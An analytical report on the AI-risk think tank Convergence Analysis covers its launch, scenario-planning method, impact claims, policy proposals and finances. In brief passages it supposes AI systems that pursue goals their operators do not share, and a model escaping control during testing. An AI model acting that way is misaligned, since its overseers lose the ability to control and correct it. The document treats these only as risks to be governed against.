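# David Kristoffersson's reports on Convergence Analysis: its launch, 2024 impact review and funding appeal

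## Convergence Analysis and the case made for it at its 2024 launch

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit think tank that works on existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's future prospects. David Kristoffersson, its chief executive, founded it with Justin Shovelain. He has made the case for it in two main posts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In March 2024 he announced Convergence as a research institute. A year later he posted its impact review, the organisation's own account of its work in 2024 and the difference it made, with an appeal for funds. Convergence also publishes on LessWrong, a related forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. On both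 sites, readers' votes give each post a score called karma.

### From research collaboration to institute

In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Kristoffersson and his colleague Deric Cheng (2024) trace the organization to 2017, when Kristoffersson and Shovelain started a research collaboration on existential risk strategy. Until 2021, the two worked with a changing group of collaborators, published some of their findings on the forums and advised outside groups such as Lionheart Ventures. From 2021 to 2023 they built a larger team and the foundations of an institution, which they launched on 7 March 2024 with ten people whose fields ranged from technical AI alignment and hardware to ethics and philosophy.

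The early work was broader and more theoretical than what followed. On the donation site Every.org, Convergence Analysis describes its core activity as "strategy research", basic interdisciplinary work on how advanced technologies such as AI, nuclear technology and bioengineering could endanger civilisation. Two early posts on Kristoffersson's LessWrong page discuss information hazards (harm from sharing true information) and how altruistic projects can backfire. The 2024 launch narrowed the subject to AI and added policy work and public outreach. Kristoffersson and Cheng explain the change by saying that timelines to advanced AI had shortened, so society needed clarity soon about the paths ahead.

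Convergence uses two terms for advanced AI throughout its writing. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Because the first definition concerns effects and the second abilities, AI could in principle meet either one without the other.

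### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps that lead from its work to the result it wants. Convergence's theory has three steps, each with a research or outreach programme.

Kristoffersson and Cheng start with understanding the problem. They see "a serious dearth of research" on how likely each AI scenario is, what would cause it, and what society would look like afterwards. The scenario programme would identify pathways to catastrophe and the parameters on which AI futures differ, then test governance strategies against the resulting set of scenarios. Kristoffersson and Cheng assume that people currently make bad decisions because they lack a shared picture of the possible futures, and that a published map would help to supply one.

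The next part of the plan is to say concretely what people can do. By early 2024 there had been dozens of public calls for particular AI policies, many of them without detailed analysis of feasibility, effectiveness or side effects. A policymaker or chief executive who wanted an informed view had to work through "dozens of scattered resources over many weeks", and different readers ended up with different vocabularies and priorities. One thorough report per proposal would save readers that work and make agreement easier. This is the most concrete part of the plan, because it is clear who would read the reports and what difficulty they have. But it assumes that a lack of analysis is what holds policy back, and a legislator who has read the analysis may still face a hostile committee.

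The last step is to spread the results through books, podcasts and other media. Kristoffersson and Cheng argue that the public had begun to worry about AI but had little idea how its dangers might appear in the near future, and that most people had never heard of practical ways to govern it. The launch post does not explain how a better-informed public would change what governments or AI companies do.

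A fuller version was due within three months as a report called *Convergence's Theory of Change*, which would set out a strategic plan for reducing existential risk from TAI. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, lists no report of that name among the organisation's outputs, although it says that its work follows "our theory of change". The nearest substitute is a short section with a diagram in the research agenda for the scenario programme. Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) posted that agenda, *AI Clarity*, in May 2024, by which time Convergence had given the programme the same name. Kristoffersson was one of the four authors.

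The agenda describes some of the middle steps in the chain. Research on scenarios and policies deepens understanding, and Convergence then informs "key parties" by building consensus among AI safety researchers, raising public awareness and advising governments. Bullock and colleagues hope this will lead to closer agreement between researchers, policymakers and the public, better governance policies, and funding for the strategies that matter most. Better decisions should then steer AI development away from catastrophe. The agenda gives no evidence that think-tank research has influenced decisions in this way before, and it sets no measure of whether the steps are working. A reader would want to know the counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without Convergence.

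The authors consider that the work could do harm. A detailed scenario might show developers a quicker route to TAI or draw investors' attention to the power of advanced AI. They propose to limit such information hazards, an old concern, by keeping to general insights, leaving out specific technical detail and reviewing the effects of their publications as they go.

Why should a group worried about AI catastrophe spend its effort on institutions and the public, and leave the engineering of safe systems to others? In the impact review, Convergence Analysis calls AI risk a "sociotechnical problem", one that technical work cannot solve unless governing institutions and the public are involved as well. The review states this without arguing for it. An argument does exist in an earlier Convergence post, Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which sorts the routes to disaster, or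 threat models, into four kinds:

- intentional misuse, such as an engineered pandemic or an authoritarian government's surveillance;
- structural pressure, such as a race between companies or states that pushes each to deploy dangerous systems;
- accidents in complex systems;
- "agential" threats, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators do not share.

Technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, addresses the last of these. Katzke points out that even if alignment turns out to be easy, that would remove only the agential threats. An obedient system will still obey someone who wants to build a weapon, and two rivals with obedient systems can still race. This seems right, but how much it supports Convergence's choice of work depends on how much of the total risk lies outside the agential category, and the agenda lists this among the things key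 actors disagree about.

### The argument for scenario planning

Katzke's post appeared in February 2024, a month before the launch, and the launch post links to it as the scenario programme's first article. It begins with the poor record of AI forecasting. A large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues found that they disagreed widely and that their answers changed with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, one analysis found that the forecasters narrowly beat chance. A more favourable analysis of other AI questions gave Metaculus a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, where perfect foresight scores 0 and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. Forecasting whether humanity will survive TAI is also hard because forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and there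 are no past arrivals of TAI to count.

Perhaps the forecasters lacked knowledge of AI and the experts lacked training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute brought domain experts together with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, in a tournament on existential risks. After months of debate, the experts still gave much higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, and neither group had persuaded the other. But Bullock and colleagues add that both groups ranked AI above every other cause of human extinction, and for some decisions that ranking is enough.

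Katzke proposes scenario planning, which means testing strategies against several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. The planner chooses a few strategic parameters, such as the time until TAI or the difficulty of alignment, gives each a few values, and treats each combination as a scenario. For example, suppose there are three possible timelines, which Katzke borrows from the economist Anton Korinek, and a government can put its effort into only one of two strategies. An international treaty is powerful but slow to negotiate, while national controls on the leading AI companies are weaker but quick. The example and its scores, out of ten, are invented.

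| Strategy | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International treaty | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| National controls | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A government that trusted a forecast of 20 years would choose the treaty, but the table gives the treaty a score of only 2 if AGI comes in five years. A government that most wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose national controls, whose lowest score is 5. One that wants the best average score needs to estimate *p*, the probability that AGI comes in about five years. The treaty's expected score is 8 − 6*p* and that of national controls is 6 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, and national controls have the higher expected score when *p* is above that.

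Scenario planning therefore still requires some forecasting, though less of it. Katzke accepts this and calls scenario planning a complement to forecasting, useful partly because it identifies the right questions to forecast. In the example, the choice depends only on whether the chance of the five-year case is above or below 40%, so it makes no difference whether AGI otherwise takes 20 years or stays out of sight.

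But real problems have more than one parameter, and the parameters interact. Someone who prefers a long timeline in general might prefer a short one if alignment were easy. Judging each parameter separately would miss that, but judging every combination soon becomes impossible. Katzke puts the limit for plain reasoning at four to six parameters. A paper on EU competition law by Hua and Belfield used five and had 486 combinations, while one by Kilian and colleagues used 14 and had 15,116,544. Kilian and colleagues got down to four scenarios by surveying experts and using a computational method to find clusters in the answers, so their approach relies on expert forecasts, which scenario planning was meant to avoid. Katzke advises beginning with a narrow scope, such as short timelines, and Convergence did so. The launch post gave priority to scenarios with TAI in under 15 years, and the agenda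 two months later described short timelines as about 10 years.

A strategy also needs a goal. Katzke uses the term "theory of victory" for a description of how humanity avoids existential catastrophe. In AI governance, it describes what lasting success would look like and how to reach it. A good theory of victory should be plausible, practical enough to act on, and lead to success that lasts. A low but constant risk fails the last condition, since a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63% over a century.

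Kristoffersson has since argued for this research himself, in reply to an EA Forum user who said that "we know what we need to know" about timelines and that people should favour interventions that work whatever the timeline. Kristoffersson liked the idea of timeline-robust interventions but disagreed that enough was known. He replied that asking when AGI arrives is too narrow, because the safety and governance measures people need depend on what kind of AI will exist and what humans will be doing with it. For example, he said, teaching AI systems human values looked much easier than early safety researchers had expected, while verifying that a far more intelligent system acts in people's interests remained unsolved. This supports his argument, since a group that had fixed its agenda on the earlier expectations would have put effort in the wrong place. He thought such questions deserved "very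 strong efforts", though not that everyone should work on them.

### What readers objected to

Readers of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* on LessWrong left 12 comments, counting replies, and several were substantial. The most damaging to the argument concerned the tournament. One reader cited an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, who said that hardly any of the "experts" had real expertise in machine learning and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. If McCluskey is right, the failure to converge is stronger evidence about the participants than about whether anyone can forecast AI. According to another comment, extrapolating computing budgets, hardware prices and scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size and data) already beats the tournament, and the best forecasters mostly work at frontier labs and cannot share what they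 know. This weakens Katzke's evidence more than the conclusion, because a think tank outside the labs still has to plan without those forecasts.

Another commenter defended the clustering method, arguing that experts may disagree about when AGI will arrive but agree about how one development leads to another. In that case, scenarios built from their answers could be more accurate than the answers themselves. Katzke agreed in principle but doubted this would work in practice, because 14 variables make 91 pairs and experts would have to agree on a great many of them. Katzke added that the survey evidence suggested even their agreement might depend on how they were asked.

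A reader of the post on theories of victory objected that a constant risk is acceptable if it is low enough, such as one catastrophe in many millions of years, and that reaching that level is nearly all of the difficulty. Katzke conceded that such a rate would count as sustainable. An Anthropic employee, speaking personally, disputed the post's remark that the company's safety policy was written with only misuse and autonomous replication in mind. Katzke replied that the remark referred to the risks the policy explicitly lists.

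The rest of the series drew less argument. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page shows no comments on the March 2024 follow-up about TAI and scenario planning. One reader of the agenda, which Convergence Analysis also posted on LessWrong, complained that describing AGI as "rivaling" the industrial revolution was a strong understatement. None of these objections concerned the later steps of the theory of change, from published research to a changed decision.

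### What the launch post promised

For the three months after 7 March 2024, Kristoffersson and Cheng told readers to expect:

- the theory-of-change report;
- research agendas for both the scenario and the governance programmes;
- *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a review of government regulation for AI safety;
- a paper on a possible US registry of AI chips, covering its feasibility and side effects;
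- a series of articles on AI scenarios;
- *All Thinks Considered*, a podcast on critical thinking and AI hosted by Christopher DiCarlo, a senior researcher at Convergence.

For 2024 they promised to compile the scenario work into "two major technical reports" and announced a series of detailed studies of single policy proposals, such as chip registration and incident-reporting databases. They gave no dates for two books under way: *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Justin Bullock of Convergence and already with the publisher, and DiCarlo's *Building a God*, on the consequences of creating a superintelligent machine. By May, the agenda for the scenario work instead described blog posts that would "coalesce under two major themes", exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies, and did not mention the two technical reports.

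## What the 2024 impact review reports, and how far its claims hold

In March 2025 Convergence Analysis reported on its first full year, in which a team of nine published 20 articles. AI Clarity, the scenario programme, produced over 170 pages, ran Threshold 2030, a conference on the economics of AI, and set up the AI Scenarios Network, a group of more than 30 researchers from different organisations. The governance programme produced over 300 pages and an academic handbook. AI Awareness, the outreach programme, produced a popular book, 23 podcast episodes, two introductory courses with Toronto Metropolitan University, and TikTok videos with 184,000 views.

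Most of these figures count outputs, so they show that Convergence did the work but not whether anyone used it. The TikTok views, coverage in ten media outlets and just over 200 newsletter subscriptions measure attention. Some of the attention came from people in the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, put Convergence's review of AI regulation in its governance curriculum. CFG, a European think tank, met regularly with other researchers in the AI Scenarios Network while it drafted its own scenarios. Convergence calls the network a coalition, but CFG calls it an "informal study group".

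A funder would most like to see that Convergence's work changed someone's decision. The organization's main claims of that kind concern a US reporting rule, an EU code of practice and a proposal in the US Congress.

### Promises and delivery

Convergence delivered most of what Kristoffersson and Cheng promised at the launch, and the policy papers came on time.

| Promise in March 2024 | Outcome |
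|---|---|
| Theory-of-change report, within three months | Not among the review's listed outputs |
| Scenario research agenda, within three months | May 2024 |
| Governance research agenda, within three months | Not among the review's listed outputs |
| Review of AI regulation, within three months | May 2024 |
| Paper on a US chip registry, within three months | April 2024 |
| Two major technical reports on scenarios, in 2024 | Shorter articles; a 171-page report on AI timelines in February 2025 |
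| Studies of single policy proposals | Chip registration and model registries |
| Podcast, every two weeks | 23 episodes |
| *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, no date | October 2024 |
| *Building a God*, no date | January 2025 |

The missing governance agenda may exist, since the list of outputs also leaves out the scenario agenda, which Bullock and colleagues did publish.

The counts are less consistent than the table suggests. Convergence Analysis lists ten articles and reports for one research programme and nine for the other, which makes 19, not 20. It counts 49 chapters in the handbook in two passages and 50 in a third. The opening summary calls the 184,000 TikTok views 184,000 "viewers", although one person can watch many videos. These slips are small, and two questions of credit matter more.

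Work on the handbook began in 2020 and involved 75 contributors, and the book was already with the publisher at the launch. It is a real achievement for Justin Bullock, its editor, but a funder estimating what Convergence produces in a year should mostly exclude it.

The review gives two publication dates for DiCarlo's 352-page book *Building a God*, December 2024 and January 2025. Convergence counts the book among its 2024 outputs and again among the "five major publications" of early 2025. Those five also include the full report on the Threshold 2030 conference, although the conference took place in 2024.

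### Threshold 2030

Convergence and Metaculus held the conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and funds work on it, paid for the event. Convergence Analysis puts attendance at 25 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters, while the organisers' summary gives 30. The summary lists all three organisers among the participants' employers, so the extra five may be the organisers' staff.

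The organisers asked attendees to consider three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the first, AI systems are better versions of existing language models and still act only when people direct them. In the second, they beat people at 95% of well-defined tasks but are poor at combining tasks and need oversight. In the third, they outperform people at all cognitive work and could take over nearly any job.

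On the first day, attendees wrote accounts of the economy and society in each scenario, an exercise known as worldbuilding. On the second, they split into five groups and drew causal models, which link measurable factors to economic outcomes. In one model, the median length of a clinical trial in 2030 depends partly on how governments regulate AI drug testing and affects how fast productivity grows. Another group modelled inequality with the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. Metaculus ran forecasting exercises on both days.

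The written accounts described dramatic changes, including 40% unemployment under the third scenario, with governments paying a universal basic income. But when the same people forecast what would actually happen by 2030, they expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a 2% rise in global unemployment and little change in labour's share of national income.

The two results are compatible because the worldbuilding took each scenario as given, while the forecasts used the attendees' own expectations. Many attendees thought that weak infrastructure and slow institutions would delay the use of AI until well after it became capable. The difference between the results is a reasonable argument for scenario planning, since anyone who saw only the forecasts would have no reason to prepare for the 40% case. But the attendees came by invitation, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what economists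 in general believe.

They also found very little research on concrete economic policies for advanced AI, and Convergence made that gap its main project for 2025.

### Three theories of victory

*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a Convergence post from June 2024, develops a theory of victory from the earlier work on scenario planning. The authors add that success must leave humanity free to choose its future, so a perfectly safe dictatorship would not count. They also say the theory should work in every plausible scenario, which probably means a set of conditional plans, such as one strategy for short timelines and another for long ones.

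They also quantify lasting success as an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". This is weaker than it sounds, because even an expected time of 1,000 years, with a constant annual risk of 0.1%, leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first century.

They then discuss three candidates.

Under a **moratorium**, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold, indefinitely, and control access to computing power to enforce the ban. Success would remove the risk and leave humanity free to lift the ban later, but every government and company has a strong reason to cheat. The authors compare this with nuclear weapons, where coordination was easier because a bomb has only one use and building one takes facilities that inspectors and satellites can often find. AI is useful for almost everything, and a thief can copy a trained model.

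A reader on LessWrong thought the authors had understated the problem. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may one day run on a home computer, so a permanent ban would eventually have to cover laptops as well as data centres. The reader also thought controlling data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years, which seems a good reason to treat a temporary pause and a permanent ban as different proposals.

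An **"AI Leviathan"** is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could impose it alone, or several developers could set it up together. It solves the enforcement problem, but mistakes in its design might be permanent, and nobody has worked out who should build it or how it would represent humanity's interests.

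The authors offer a test for when a Leviathan is not worth building: when the first transformative AI system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without its help. The test should instead compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30%, and an ordinary moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding and an 80% chance of failing. The authors' test rejects the Leviathan because 30% is more than 20%, even though the Leviathan could succeed up to 70% of the time.

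Under **defensive acceleration**, governments fund and reward defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity and pandemic protection, to keep defence ahead of attack. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The strategy preserves choice because it permanently bans no technology. But companies follow profit, and it is often unclear in advance whether an invention will help attackers or defenders. Slowing offensive technologies may also require international agreement, which is what makes a moratorium so hard. One EA Forum reader objected that the attacker always has the advantage in software security.

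The authors do not choose among the three theories, but suggest that defensive acceleration might work best alongside another theory. They urge people in AI governance to state their preferred theories explicitly, but do not state Convergence's own.

The post attracted attention from other researchers. BlueDot Impact's course notes include a summary of it and a question about whether a theory of victory is less "action-oriented" than a strategy. Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures worked with Convergence on a December 2024 follow-up that compared three similar strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty.

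### The model registry proposal

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes the governance programme's most detailed proposal, that each national government keep a database of the most advanced AI models and that developers supply the information. Governments already keep similar registries in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration registers drugs and medical devices, and the EU requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of more than a tonne a year. For AI, governments mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them.

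With a registry, officials would know which models a law applies to and could later add rules for them, such as audits or incident reports. McKernon and colleagues do not include licences or compulsory safety standards in their proposal. They argue that tests of AI safety are too immature to enforce with confidence, and that developers would fight a more demanding scheme.

As an example, they suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any of these conditions:

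- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while running;
- its training used at least 10²³ operations, and its data or proven abilities concern a high-risk area such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

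They chose these values to exclude every model released before January 2024 and to catch the next generation.

The developer would report the model's size, training computation and architecture in outline, and where its data came from. The entry would also cover security measures, the results of any safety tests, the model's purpose, and how the company monitors it after release. No particular test would be required. Almost all of this would be confidential, but anyone could check whether a model was on the register.

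Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and check its entry twice a year. Similar models could share an entry to save paperwork. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a new version at 2.2 × 10²⁶ would only need its name added, but one at 2.5 × 10²⁶ would need a full submission because it is more than 20% above the old maximum. Companies that use AI would have to verify that their models were registered. McKernon and colleagues expect this requirement to work better than fines on developers, which they also propose, because it removes the market for unregistered models.

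The weak point is that registration is tied to release, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use would never have to register it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone steals it. In the long run, they want governments to examine models earlier, but they think this would take far more public capacity than exists.

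### The US reporting rule

The US government had already proposed to collect information at an earlier stage. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce, through Executive Order 14110, to collect information on powerful AI models with possible military or other dangerous uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), or BIS, posted a proposed rule on 9 September 2024. According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would also have to report very large computing clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

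Convergence Analysis says in one place that it "consulted on" the proposed rule, and in another that its advice "directly informed" the rule. It also says that the registry report influenced US regulation through formal consultation with BIS.

The dates do not support the stronger version of the claim. The registry report is dated September 2024 on its cover, and Convergence lists it under October. McKernon and colleagues cite the BIS document and object to its quarterly schedule, so they finished the report after the rule was out. Earlier drafts or conversations might still have reached BIS, but Convergence gives no date for its advice and names no passage that changed because of it. The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not point to influence either, since it was already in Biden's order. BIS notes in the Federal Register that the order dictated much of what companies would have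 to report.

Formal comments were due by 11 October 2024 and could only have affected a final version of the rule. Other groups published theirs. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked on FLI's behalf for a confidential channel through which AI company employees could report concerns, and for a registry of AI chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also called for a reporting channel for individual staff and outsiders. A comment from Convergence is not easy to find, though one may be in the official docket.

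The rule was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that proposed rulemaking under the order stopped the same day. Convergence published its review two months later and still presented the rule as evidence of influence, without mentioning the revocation.

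### The EU code and the chip registry

The EU claim is harder to judge. The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice helps companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Convergence Analysis says the Code incorporated recommendations and specific language from its registry work. But the Code was still a draft in March 2025 and was not finalized until July. Convergence neither quotes the language nor identifies the draft, so a reader cannot tell which words it means or whether the final Code kept them. Similar subject matter would not be enough to show that the Code drew on Convergence's work. As McKernon and colleagues point out, the Act already required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, so anyone drafting the Code had to address some of the same topics.

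Convergence says the registry report also served as a consultation document for the Paris AI Action Summit, and that the summit's consultation report cited it several times. Those citations would show that the organisers noticed the work, which is worth something, but not that it changed any of the summit's decisions.

Convergence Analysis is more candid about the chip registry. Its proposal led to a collaboration with researchers from the think tanks RAND, CNAS and IAPS, and their joint version reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through its then chairman, Michael McCaul. The proposal was "ultimately tabled", meaning it went no further, though Convergence thought it might return. Convergence published its own chip paper also in April 2024, so the collaboration probably began before the paper came out.

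Any bill still pending in that Congress lapsed in January 2025. Six months after the committee's decision, FLI was still asking BIS for a chip registry. The BIS rule would have given the government some of the same information, namely the location and power of the largest clusters, but it ended when Biden's order did. Neither Congress nor BIS had created a registry by the time of the review.

### What a counterfactual estimate would need

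The review gives none of the three quantities needed to estimate the difference Convergence made to a decision: the probability of the decision with Convergence's work (*p*₁), the probability without it (*p*₀), and the value of the decision (*V*). The counterfactual impact is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*.

For the BIS rule, *V* fell close to zero once the government stopped work on it. Even if the rule had survived, credit would have been hard to assign. FLI and IAPS both asked for a way to let employees report concerns, and if BIS had agreed, each could have claimed the change even though the other's request might have been enough. For the handbook, *p*₀ is high, because Bullock had nearly finished it before the launch.

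Threshold 2030 and the AI Scenarios Network are better candidates, because there is no sign that anyone else was about to organise them. The unknown for both is *V*, which depends on what participants later did with the ideas and contacts.

The review comes closest to estimating *p*₀ when it describes some topics, including model registration, as neglected. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that they were "not the first call" for a model registration framework. China had announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021, and they cite an article titled *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Their contribution was a more detailed design, so the relevant *p*₀ is the chance that officials would have reached a similar design without it.

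Convergence could gather better evidence without spending much. To support a policy claim, it could publish its dated advice beside the official text from before and after, and ask an official what would have happened without the advice. For the conference, it could ask attendees a year later which projects they had started because of it.

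## Team, finances and the 2025 funding appeal, with the response from readers and funders

The review closes with an appeal for $880,000 to keep Convergence's team going for another year, or up to $4.15 million to more than double the team. Outsiders can check parts of the appeal, because US charities file public tax returns and one of Convergence's main funders publishes its decisions.

### The team

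The launch post described a team of ten in March 2024. In the review, Convergence Analysis says it started that year with eight people and finished it with nine. Harry Day, the first chief operating officer, left. Michael Keough joined to take over operations, and Gwyn Glasser joined as a researcher.

They do not explain the figure of ten. The most likely reason is that the launch post counted people more loosely, since Convergence legally has no employees. Siviq, a website that republishes US charities' tax data, shows no salaries in Convergence's 2024 return but $661,173 in "team fees". The 2023 return has a similar entry for "research contractors". With no payroll to define the team, someone who worked a few hours a month could appear in one count but not the other.

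Kristoffersson wrote on the EA Forum that he thinks AI safety groups recruit too much from their own circle, and that he made an effort to look beyond it when hiring. Applicants had to care about impact and take AI risk and fairly short timelines seriously, but they did not need to know the field's jargon or its prominent people.

### Income and spending in 2024

Convergence's 2024 budget was $950,000. Of this, $768,000 went to staff, $77,000 to the Threshold 2030 conference, $25,000 to travel and $80,000 to other costs, half of which was publicity for *Building a God*. Convergence says it raised about $800,000 during the year. The sources it lists add up to $794,000, and outside records match only some of them.

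| Source | Amount in the review | Outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments from earlier funders | $300,000 | No clear match |
| FLI, grant on AI and power concentration | $280,000 | No clear match |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $87,000 | $67,000 |
| FLI, for Threshold 2030 | $77,000 | $77,116, through the Foresight Institute |
| New individual donations | $50,000 | None expected |

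The tax return gives higher totals, $964,890 in revenue and $978,010 in expenses. Part of the difference comes from two projects that Convergence hosts. Modeling Cooperation, which studies competition between AI developers, spent $28,628, and a project on technologies for pandemic defence spent $26,630. Without them, expenses were $922,752, within 3% of the budget in the review.

The income is harder to reconcile, because the return shows $171,000 more than the review. Some of that probably belonged to the hosted projects, but they spent only $55,000 between them, and the return does not divide income by project. Timing could also explain some of the difference, since Convergence records money for tax purposes when it arrives and may use a different rule for "funds raised".

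Grantable's *Convergence Analysis* page, which collects grants from funders' tax filings, lists three payments in 2024. One is the $77,116 from the Foresight Institute, which presumably passed on FLI's money for the conference. Another is $320,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants). FLI sometimes pays through such funds, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, so the $320,000 may include the $280,000 award, but the records don't confirm this.

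Cause IQ, another charity database, lists $250,000 from the donor-advised fund manager DAFgiving360 in the year to June 2024. The money almost certainly arrived in 2023, though it looks like one of the earlier commitments. Convergence received $336,000 in contributions in 2023, and subtracting a known grant of $86,000 leaves exactly $250,000.

### What the funders' decisions imply

The FLI award is the best sign of outside confidence in Convergence. FLI ran an open competition on ways to stop AI from concentrating power, sent proposals to outside experts for confidential review, and funded 13 projects. It expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000, so Convergence's $280,000 was an ordinary award.

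The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was less generous. It runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2024, twelve recommenders estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and software turned their estimates into grants. Six recommenders formed the Main Track, three a Fairness Track and three a Freedom Track. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $48,000 for Convergence's scenario programme from the Freedom Track and nothing from the other two. The programme received another $19,000 from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates, for a total of $67,000.

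The review's figure of $87,000 from SFF probably counts $20,000 twice. SFF's table lists a total of $67,000 for Convergence and, beside it, a $20,000 "speculation grant", an advance paid before the round ended. SFF says such advances added $0.85 million to the round, counting only the amounts by which they exceeded its final recommendations. Seven organisations in the table had advances that exceeded their recommendations, and the excess amounts add up to $0.85 million. Convergence is not one of them, so its $67,000 already included the advance. Founders Pledge, a charity that handles some of SFF's payments, reported giving Convergence $47,000 that year, which matches the remainder. The table lists no second grant to Convergence, and the discrepancy is only about 2% of the year's income.

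About three-quarters of the roughly 80 recipients in the table received more than Convergence, but grant size is a poor guide to quality because larger organisations ask for more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) is closer to a ranking. It reports a simulation of how the same recommenders would have allocated an extra $5 million or $10 million. Convergence would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $70,000 from an extra $10 million.

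The zero is not as bad as it looks, since more than half of the 54 entries show a zero at the first level, including those for two well-regarded technical groups, METR and the Alignment Research Center. Convergence may also have received a small grant, because SFF left out amounts below a minimum and the listed grants add up to only $2.9 million of the $5 million. Still, the recommenders would have funded many other groups before giving Convergence more, and $70,000 would have covered about one month of its 2025 budget.

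The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the Freedom Track's recommenders, later gave his own view in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025). He rated Convergence's need for funding as high and his confidence in the recommendation as low. He found its scenario planning the most exciting part of its work, though less neglected than a year earlier, and advised donors to read the 2024 reports and judge for themselves.

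### How long the money would last

Convergence said in March 2025 that its funds would run out in June. Its 2025 budget was $875,000, or about $73,000 a month, with 94% going to staff. It needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year and wanted another $440,000 as a six-month reserve. It had raised $200,000 in January and February, all from new individual donors, which was four times what such donors gave in all of 2024.

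The tax return suggests that the June date was either cautious or left something out. At the budgeted rate, Convergence's money would have lasted as follows:

| Money counted | Amount | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2024 | $422,437 | Late June 2025 |
| Cash and the new donations | $622,437 | Mid-September 2025 |
| All assets and the new donations | $878,584 | End of December 2025 |

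The June date fits if only the cash is counted. The last row includes $256,147 listed on the return only as "other assets", which Convergence may not have been able to spend. Some of the cash may have belonged to the hosted projects, and some of the new donations may have been promised but not yet paid. If the June date included the full $200,000, Convergence began the year with only about $237,500 available for its own work. The difference matters to donors because an organisation with three months of funding left needs a quick decision, while one with nine months can wait for the next grant round.

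### The three funding scenarios

Convergence offered donors three plans, each starting when the existing money ran out. Dividing the amount for each plan by the number of people and months gives a rough cost per person per month.

| Plan | Amount | Team | Months | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $880,000 | 9 | 12 | $8,150 |
| Moderate growth | $1,850,000 | 14 | 18 | $7,340 |
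| Strategic growth | $4,150,000 | 20 | 30 | $6,920 |

The base plan uses the same $880,000 that Convergence elsewhere divides into six months of operations and a six-month reserve. By July 2026 the team would have spent the reserve too, so Convergence would need to raise more before then.

The lower cost per person in the growth plans assumes that every new colleague starts on the first day. If the nine current members continue to cost $8,150 a month each, they would use $1.32 million over the 18 months of the moderate plan. That would leave $530,000 for five new people, or about $5,900 a month each. The strategic plan gives almost the same figure for its eleven new people. This seems low for new hires who include a communications director and senior researchers, since the 2025 budget allows about $7,640 a month in staff costs for each current member.

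Gradual hiring would explain this. If new people cost as much as current ones, the moderate plan pays for about 13 months of each new person's work, so they would start on average five months in, compared with about eight months in the strategic plan. Both delays are realistic, but they mean a donor would fund less additional work than the headcounts imply. The plans also leave little room for pay rises or another conference.

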